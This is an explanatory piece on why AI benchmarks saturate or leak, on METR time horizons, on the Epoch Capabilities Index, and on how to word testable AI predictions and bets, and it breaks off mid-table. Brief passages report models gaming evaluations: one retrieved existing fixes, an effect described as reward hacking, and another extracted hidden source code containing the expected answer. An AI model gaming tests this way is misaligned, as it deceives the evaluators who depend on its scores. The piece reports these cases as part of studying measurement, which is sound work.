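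In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels "Flawed". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls OpenAI's reversal the most visible example of problems that researchers had pointed out for years. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic instead looked for problems that the model seemed to have memorized and left them out of the headline score, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

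OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it had similar faults. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable.

The best model had scored 80.3% on this benchmark, which is suspiciously high because roughly a quarter of the problems have faults that could make a correct solution fail. Some of the broken problems have tests that are too easy to pass, but a model that solved only the problems without those faults would score about 75%. To score higher, it would have to guess, remember or look up some unstated requirements. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro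 came from retrieving the existing fix.

### Telling the causes apart

The most useful tool for separating these causes is a set of fresh parallel items, which the designer writes to the same specification as the old ones and keeps away from developers. Suppose a model now scores 95% on Errands, the invented planning benchmark. The designers could write one set of items with new households and timetables in the same style, and a second set in a different format, such as a phone conversation in which the details come out gradually.

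| Why the model scores 95% | New items, same format | New items, different format |
|---|---|---|
| It has become better at planning | Stays high | Stays high |
| It practised the format | Stays high | Falls |
| It saw the test items | Falls | Falls |

Several causes can operate at once. If the model scored 95% on the old items, 85% on the first new set and 78% on the second, the designers could attribute about ten points to leaked items and seven to practice on the format. They would need enough items to be confident about this. With 200 old and 200 new items, the standard error of the ten-point drop is about 3 points. With 40 of each, it is 6.6 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

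The other two causes need different checks. If the answer key is wrong, good models tend to miss the same few items, and experts who look at those items will disagree with the key. If the designers set all the tasks just beyond what earlier models could do, scores will stay high on new items of the same difficulty but drop sharply on slightly harder ones.

The comparison works only if the old and new items are equally hard. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the benchmark's public problems and 14.9% on problems from companies' private code. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could difficulty, since Scale AI describes the private problems as harder. The simplest check is to give both the old and new items to people, or to a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If the people or the model also do worse on the new items, those items are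 harder.

Mercor compared five models on a public benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations and on its own extension of it. Grok 4.6's score fell from 86.0% to 61.8%, while Claude Fable 5's fell only from 78.6% to 65.3%, moving it from last place to first. Harder tasks alone would probably have lowered all five scores by more similar amounts, so some models may have trained more heavily on tasks like the public ones. But Mercor doesn't show that the two sets are equally hard, and Fable 5 may just be better at whatever makes the new tasks different.

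A designer can avoid much of this problem by disguising old items instead of writing new ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote passages near the bug without changing their behavior. They ran the projects' tests to check that the altered code still worked and still contained the bug.

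| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 problems with the clearest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming had the largest effect. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports lowered them by at most 2. The models also had to search much more. In one case, a model needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

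Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise simply made the problems harder by trying it on 110 bug reports newer than the models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one model that solved few of the problems either way. The same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified with the disguise. A similar loss on the new problems would have been only four or five, and chance could hide a difference that small.

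The drop combines memory of the test with ordinary knowledge of popular code, which isn't cheating. A human programmer who had used Django, one of the 12 projects, for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. The disguised score is more relevant to an employer whose own code is private, because a model won't have that knowledge of it.

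## Making a measurement last longer

Benchmark designers can build tests that remain informative for longer as AI improves. Each method has a drawback, usually that it costs more or that new scores can no longer be compared with old ones.

### More items and a wider range

The simplest remedy is to write more items. Suppose one model scores 95% on Errands and another scores 96%. The designers would need about 3,300 items per model to tell them apart with the usual 95% confidence, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same items. If five people spent ten minutes on each item, the human baseline alone would take 2,750 hours.

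New items help most when the best models can only just solve them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of software tasks it uses to evaluate AI agents from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central figure. Adding 58 short tasks that the model could already do would have helped much less.

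Under the logistic item curve, a wide range of difficulty makes a benchmark saturate more slowly, but most items then provide little information about any one model. With a slope of 2 and difficulties spread evenly over ten units, a model in the middle of the range has between a 10% and a 90% chance of success on only about 22 items in 100. It will get nearly all the easier items right and nearly all the harder ones wrong. A designer therefore needs several times as many items to measure that model as precisely as a narrower test would.

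The hardest items also take the most work to prepare. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that timing people on two of METR's three collections of tasks took several researcher-years, and that the human times are still incomplete.

### When every system fails

El Filali and Bedar recommend launching a benchmark with scores near zero, which leaves more room for them to rise. Such a benchmark may still not last long, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

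Scores of zero also hide differences between models. If a model fails all 100 items, its true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%.

Checking the test is also harder when every system fails an item, because the results don't show whether the item is very hard, has a wrong answer in the key, or was garbled by the harness. Errands could include each puzzle in three sizes, with two, six and twenty errands. If a model solves the smallest version, the harness is probably working, and the designers can also see how large a puzzle the model can solve. The drawback is a higher score at launch, which makes the announcement less dramatic.

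### Fresh items, open results and a date for retirement

Adding fresh items on a schedule limits the damage from leaks but makes it harder to compare scores from different years. Suppose the designers of Errands add 50 new items each January and keep 50 old ones private. This year's best model gets 90% on the old items and 80% on the new ones. The model may have seen some of the old items, or the new ones may be harder.

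If a model scores 90% on a benchmark's old items and 80% on its new ones, the new items may be harder, or the model may have seen the old ones in training. An older model can help to settle this if its training ended before anyone wrote either set. Suppose it scores 69% on the old items and 50% on the new ones. On the logistic curve, that fall corresponds to the same increase in difficulty as the fall from 90% to 80%. The new items are therefore probably just harder, and the designers can adjust for that. But this method works only if the older model remains available and the shared items stay secret, and the designers have to measure people again on the new items.

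*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that replacement items written by people tend to be better but are slow and expensive to produce, while researchers have questioned the quality of items written by language models.

The paper mainly proposes that evaluators publish each item along with the model's exact input, response and score. It also presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Evaluators can use such data to find items that every model now solves, and items that strong models miss more often than weak ones, which may mean the answer key is wrong.

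Putting results into a common format takes work. Publishing a benchmark's items risks contamination, but designers can publish the results for each item while keeping its content private. Only about 15% of METR's tasks are public, yet outsiders could recalculate its main results from the data it published.

Designers should also decide at launch when they will stop using the benchmark, before they know whose model benefits from keeping it. RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce toxic text, could no longer separate several versions of GPT by 2023, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024. The rule for Errands might be to stop quoting the overall score once models from three companies come within three points of the highest achievable score, or once an audit finds that more than 5% of the answers are wrong.

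Retiring a benchmark interrupts the record of progress, but the old test can still be useful. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a small model that drops 20 points on MMLU after a change to its training data. Its builders would learn that something had gone wrong, even though MMLU no longer separates the best models.

### METR's time horizon

A designer can also put results on a scale with no maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's version, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 50 minutes.

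METR hires professionals to do the tasks under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. In a convenient form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the *h* and β that make the model's actual results most likely. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, but the invented example below weights all tasks equally.

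| Human working time | Successes in 20 attempts | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 13 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 11% |

The best fit has an *h* of 2 hours and a β of about 1.02, so the 50% horizon is 2 hours. For any other success rate *p*,

horizon = *h* × ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^(1 ÷ β)

At 80%, the fraction (1 − 0.8) ÷ 0.8 is a quarter, and the horizon is 2 hours × 0.25^(1 ÷ 1.02), or about 31 minutes. An employer might prefer a 99% horizon, but on this curve it would be about 80 seconds, far shorter than any task in the table. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

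A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The model may finish them sooner, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

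| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

These estimates come from different versions of the task set. The last is from METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal adds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them grow about tenfold in a year.

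The error bars are very wide for the best models, mainly because there are too few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026 the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). METR had already acknowledged in its February progress report that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated, and METR (2026) called for still longer tasks. In May it labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

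The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the scale useful for only another 3.6 months. The people who attempt those tasks to establish how long they take also have to work twice as long, and fewer are likely to finish.

### How much a horizon depends on the tasks

A handful of tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the excluded tasks included a few AI research tasks on which it had scored highly. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at that kind of work.

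The slope of the fitted curve also affects the measured time horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

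Cheating can also affect the result. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

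Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

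The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the results, and asked METR for the data.

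None of these corrections would make the tasks more like ordinary jobs. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or recent hire, so someone who knows the code well could finish sooner. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

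Naam's comparison is a strong objection to treating a horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. It is a weaker objection to METR's measurements, because it covers different kinds of work and uses extrapolated figures. METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 33 is only about one and a half orders of magnitude.

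### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale without using human completion times. It applies the logistic item curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability, the benchmark's difficulty and the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Epoch estimates all of these together from the published scores.

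Two models can be placed on the same scale without taking the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 2.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

B's 88% on the old benchmark puts it one unit of ability above A, and its 12% on the new one puts it one unit below C, so C is two units above A. When models score close to the maximum on the old benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one and keep using the same scale.

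The method depends on models like B. Suppose B's developer had trained it on the old benchmark's format, and it would have scored 73% without that training. B should then be only half a unit above A, and C only one and a half, so the training would have inflated the estimate for C even though C never took the old benchmark. Epoch reduces this risk by using many benchmarks, running some tests itself, and requiring at least four results for each model. It still warns that open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be further behind than the index suggests, because their developers seem to optimize for benchmarks more aggressively.

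GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between those two models. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 16 points is a little over a year's progress.

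When Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, Astra's horizon would be about nine times GPT-5's, or 21 hours. METR reportedly found a horizon of a working week, about twice as long. Both scales show rapid progress, but an ECI score is a poor predictor of time horizon.

Small differences between scores mean little. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch refits the whole scale as new results come in. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by late October Mantell and Stewart listed it at 166.

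A single number also hides uneven abilities. Epoch publishes separate scores for some fields. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone using the general index to choose a model for programming could have picked the weaker one.

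Both fixed points on the scale are AI models, so an ECI score doesn't measure how close a model is to human ability. In November the top two models on the index still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. According to a third-party profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic built its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but too few results connect it to Epoch's public scale.

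### Tests that a judge designs

Developers can't train a model on a test's items if nobody has written them yet. In early 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" whose tasks are not set in advance. A judge designs several days of computer work for a candidate, which is either an AI or a skilled professional. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-center operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

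A judge can look for weaknesses as they appear. If an AI plans a day of errands perfectly, the judge can cancel its bus or have the dentist call with a new appointment. Developers can still train for office work in general, but that would improve the ability the test is meant to measure.

LMArena already works without a fixed set of items. Its users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers. Voting is quick enough to repeat on a very large scale, but El Filali and Bedar warn that voters may prefer long or confident answers to accurate ones. Ng's test requires judging finished work, which takes much longer.

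The main drawback is poor repeatability. Suppose an AI would pass the tests of 70% of all possible judges. With ten judges, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the observed pass rate could easily be 50% or 90%. If each test lasts three days and a professional does the same work for comparison, the ten tests take 60 person-days. A fixed benchmark with 200 items would have a standard error of about 3 points, and testing the next model would need little more than computing time.

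Judges also differ in how hard they make the work and how strictly they grade it. The comparison within each test would be fairer if judges gave the same tasks to several AI systems and a professional, and graded the work without knowing who did it. But this year's results still wouldn't be comparable with next year's, when other judges will set other work. Judges could reuse their tasks, but that would create a fixed benchmark, which can leak like any other.

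## Writing a prediction that can turn out wrong

People can read almost any benchmark score as support for what they already believed, unless they said beforehand what result would prove them wrong. The written rules that decide whether a prediction came true are its resolution criteria. A prediction about AI should specify:

- the task set, or how someone will choose it
- the threshold that counts as success
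- the permitted system, including its harness, number of attempts and maximum cost
- the date by which it has to succeed
- the judge, and who takes over if the judge drops out
- what happens to faulty items
- a probability, since someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 95% sure may both say that AI "will" do something

A testable prediction can be short. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding an interactive economic model on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. Success meant that Ho would use the result in practice. This test works for a personal forecast, but two people who disagree need a judge they both accept.

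### Making "AI cannot do real research" testable

AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, so someone who still says that "AI cannot do real research" must mean something other than finding proofs. They may mean doing experiments, where a researcher has to decide what to measure and whether the result means anything. That doubt is reasonable, but nobody could say what would refute it.

The sceptic starts with the task set and picks machine learning, where a system can run experiments without a laboratory. A hundred researchers each write down a question they plan to study, which a doctoral student could answer in about a week. They keep the questions private. In a pilot study, students produce an acceptable report on about 70% of similar questions, so the sceptic sets the threshold at 70. The first draft reads:

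> By the end of 2027, no AI system on sale to the public will write acceptable reports on at least 70 of these 100 questions for $1,000 or less per report. I am 75% sure of this.

An opponent should now look for ways that either side could win on a technicality. The easiest is for nobody to run the test. The computing alone could cost $100,000, and if nobody pays, the sceptic wins by default. The draft also doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a company could submit the best of twenty reports. And if someone publishes an answer to one of the questions during the year, a system with web access could copy it.

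"Acceptable" leaves even more room for argument. A system could run a tiny experiment on every question and report, sometimes correctly, that the evidence is inconclusive. The reviewers therefore have to decide in advance how precise an answer each question needs. They also need a rule for split verdicts. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model solved "six or seven" of ten research problems, so a bet with a threshold of seven would have had no clear winner.

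Some questions will turn out to have no answer, and each side will want to drop the ones it lost. The reviewers should remove faulty questions before they see any reports. Reviewers might also recognise AI writing and mark it down, so an editor could first rewrite every report in the same style.

The last loophole belongs to the sceptic, who could respond to a pass by saying that real research includes choosing the question, and people chose these. If that is the essential part, the test should include it. Otherwise the sceptic should agree in advance that a pass would count. A better version reads:

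> In December 2027, an independent group will test one AI system from each company that sells one to the public. Each system gets one attempt to write a report on each question, $1,000 of computing, seven days, no human help and no web pages newer than the questions. A report succeeds if at least two of three reviewers, who don't know who wrote it, accept it under standards they set beforehand. The reviewers may drop faulty questions only before seeing any reports. I am 75% sure that no system will succeed on at least 70% of the remaining questions. If one does, I was wrong that AI cannot do research of this kind. If the test doesn't take place, or the reviewers drop more than ten questions, the prediction counts as neither right nor wrong.

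This version is much narrower than the original claim because it covers only week-long projects in one field and only public systems. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and a sceptic who cares about those would have to find a company willing to submit one.

### Luck near the threshold

A fixed threshold can also give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose success means at least 85 correct answers out of 100, and a system would get 82% right over an endless supply of similar items. It will still reach 85 about one time in four.

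| True rate | Chance of 85 or more out of 100 | Chance of doing so at least once in five independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 5% | 24% |
| 82% | 26% | 78% |
| 85% | 57% | 98% |
| 88% | 86% | over 99.9% |

The five tests could be five runs of one system or one run each of five equally good systems. The figures in the last column assume new items for each test. If every test used the same 100 items, the results would be more alike, so extra tries would help less. But a prediction that "some system" will pass would still have several chances to come true by luck, which is a problem for the sceptic in the research example if many companies enter.

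Using more items makes a lucky pass less likely. With 400 items and the same 85% threshold, a system with a true rate of 82% passes less than 7% of the time. The two sides could instead require a score of 92 out of 100, which a system with a true rate of exactly 85% would reach less than 5% of the time. But a system with a true rate of 90% would then fail about two times in three. Whoever writes the prediction has to decide whether it is worse to pass a system whose true rate is too low or to fail one whose true rate is high enough.

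The more tests a system must pass at once, the more likely it is to fail one through bad luck. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives the terms of an even-odds bet that at most one of several events would occur by January 2026. One event was a model scoring above 80% in every subject of MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects. Suppose a model's true rate was 85% in every subject, and each subject had 246 questions, roughly the average. It would meet the condition only about half the time, because an unlucky score in any one subject would be enough to fail. And if more than a fifth of the official answers in a single subject were wrong, a model that answered correctly could never meet the condition.

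### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Turing had left many details of his test open, including the length of the conversation, so Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their own rules.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives those rules. Three judges each chat by text for two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or a machine, and ranks all four from least to most human. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

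The ranking requirement is stricter than it looks. At least two of the four candidates always meet it, but possibly only two, so a computer that nobody could tell from a person might fail up to half the time by chance.

The rules also don't say how many trials the computer has to pass, which could favor the computer. Each session has at least three such trials. Kurzweil can call for extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, although the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to run more than two of them. Two extra sessions and the final one would give at least nine trials. If one pass were enough, a computer with an independent 20% chance of passing each trial would have an 87% chance of succeeding over nine trials. A three-person committee writes the detailed procedures and could set the number of passes required. Kurzweil and Kapor each choose one member,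 and those two choose the third.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of judges in five-minute conversations at an event run by the University of Reading, and the Daily Dot wrote that Kurzweil had been right. But *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) pointed out that Kurzweil's bet specified a different test. Kurzweil thought the chatbot was poor and expected a long period of dubious claims.

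A much stronger result came in May 2026, when judges in a PNAS study were reported to have chosen GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time after the researchers gave it a carefully written personality (Popular AI, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, 2026). *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) gives 56% for another model. This study doesn't settle the bet either, since it didn't use the bet's two-hour interviews with three human rivals. GPT-4.5 is also far from the newest model, so its result is weak evidence of how a current one would do under the bet's rules.

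In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. They were answering the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, posted by Barnett (2020).

### Metaculus's questions on general AI

Metaculus also runs two popular questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), it requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on the Winograd schemas, score at least 600 on the math section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

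The question's details have aged badly. It requires a system to pass the kind of Turing test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. Programs could already solve most Winograd schemas by late 2019, before the question was posted. The system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Today's models train on much of the web, which probably includes more than ten, and their developers don't publish full lists of the training data. On a strict reading, a model that proves new theorems might not qualify because its training data included too many SAT exams.

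The harder question is about the first "general" AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of most of the criteria from March 2026. The system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it
- assemble a model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions once it has suitable robot hands
- average at least 90% on MMLU
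- get at least 90% of the interview-level problems right on its first answer in APPS, a programming benchmark

An MMLU result can depend on what the system is permitted to do. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90% only by taking a vote among its own answers. The criteria allow "a single unified software system", and people could disagree about whether that includes such voting. The Turing test condition is also unclear about whether a lucky pass counts, because the system has to pass "reliably" yet a single demonstration is enough.

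Forecasters' median dates for the two questions have moved unevenly.

| Date of estimate | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The June estimate comes from Metaculus, and the latest ones come from a later Metaculus list of questions. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the estimated date for weakly general AI moved eight months further into the future, even though models were improving quickly. One possible reason is that forecasters had to predict when a system would have the abilities, when someone would run a qualifying test, and whether Metaculus would accept it.

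Phrasing the same question differently can also change people's answers. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

### Gary Marcus's lists and the bet with Miles Brundage

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, has offered several bets on lists of tasks. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to a bet on how soon AGI would arrive (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, 2022). In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus recalls that the tasks included following the plot of a film and of a novel, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

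In December 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms, which include ten tasks that can all be done without a body.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
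| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best people | Write a Pulitzer-caliber book; write an Oscar-caliber screenplay; make a Nobel-caliber discovery; convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form |

If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. But both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet mostly determines who picks the charity. The stakes are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than the 91% figure suggests.

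In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. A related Metaculus question gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030. Both questions drew on Marcus's idea of what AI lacks, but the second forecast was much higher because that question had a lower threshold, an easier list of tasks and two more years.

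Seven of the ten tasks don't mention a prize, so a score of eight requires success on at least one of the three that do. "Pulitzer-caliber" has no scoring rule, so the outcome could depend on the judges' taste. Marcus and Brundage gave the judges broad discretion and agreed to choose them together. The terms do cap resources at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and they rule out using ten completely separate systems.

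The judges have to decide whether each task was feasible by the deadline, even if nobody had tried it. They can therefore reach a verdict without a test, which matters because a company has little reason to pay for an Oscar-caliber screenplay just to settle a bet. But they may then have to estimate what a system could have done on a task it never attempted, which is much harder than grading a finished screenplay.

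The standard for the proof task became clearer after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a failure. The papers may rely only on results that are in existing libraries of formal mathematics or that the AI can derive with a little extra reading. Requiring 20 out of 20 makes luck important again, because a system that converts 95% of such papers correctly would pass only about 36% of the time, and one that converts 99% would pass about 82%.

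The bet ends in just over a year. AI has moved closer to some of the tasks, for example by playing unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as people. The discovery task could cause the biggest dispute, because it requires a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery with little or no human involvement. AI has solved major mathematical problems since the two men made the bet, but the judges would have to decide whether a proof is a scientific discovery and how much people contributed to it.

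A clear loss for Brundage wouldn't show that AI is below human level because, as one reader commented on the announcement, few people can write a prize-winning book. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

### ARC Prize's 85% threshold

ARC Prize offered money for meeting a much simpler standard. Its grand prize requires a system to score 85% on private puzzles, offline and within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024, but it used far more computing than the prize allows and was tested on the semi-private set. The grand prize stayed unclaimed, yet someone who had predicted only that "AI will reach 85% on ARC-AGI" could have said they were right.

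The same thing happened with version 2. GPT-5.6 had passed 85% on ARC Prize's leaderboard by July 2026, but no competition entry did so under the prize's conditions until later that year. A forecast that any AI would pass 85% would therefore have come true earlier than a forecast that a cheap, offline system would.

Luck also matters, because many teams enter. A system that solves 82% of such puzzles on average would score at least 85% on a set of 120 about 23% of the time. If ten such systems each took the test on fresh puzzles, at least one would almost certainly pass. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, more than two standard errors above the threshold, so it probably didn't pass by luck.

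### How numerical forecasts did

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, almost the score they had forecast for 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, where Chinchilla passed their June 2023 forecast in March 2022.

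Forecasters also underestimated AI's chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a win by 2025 at about 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put it at 16% or more. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by the prediction tracker AI Forecast Ledger.

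Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025. Gemini solved five of the six problems in 2025 and missed the hardest. One of the year's best-known AI results therefore made Christiano look badly wrong or right, depending on how the prediction was worded.

The Brier score is a common way to measure how far off such probabilities were:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

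The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if the event happened and 0.01 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

| Forecast | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average if the true chance is 20% | Average if the true chance is 60% |
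|---|---|---|---|---|
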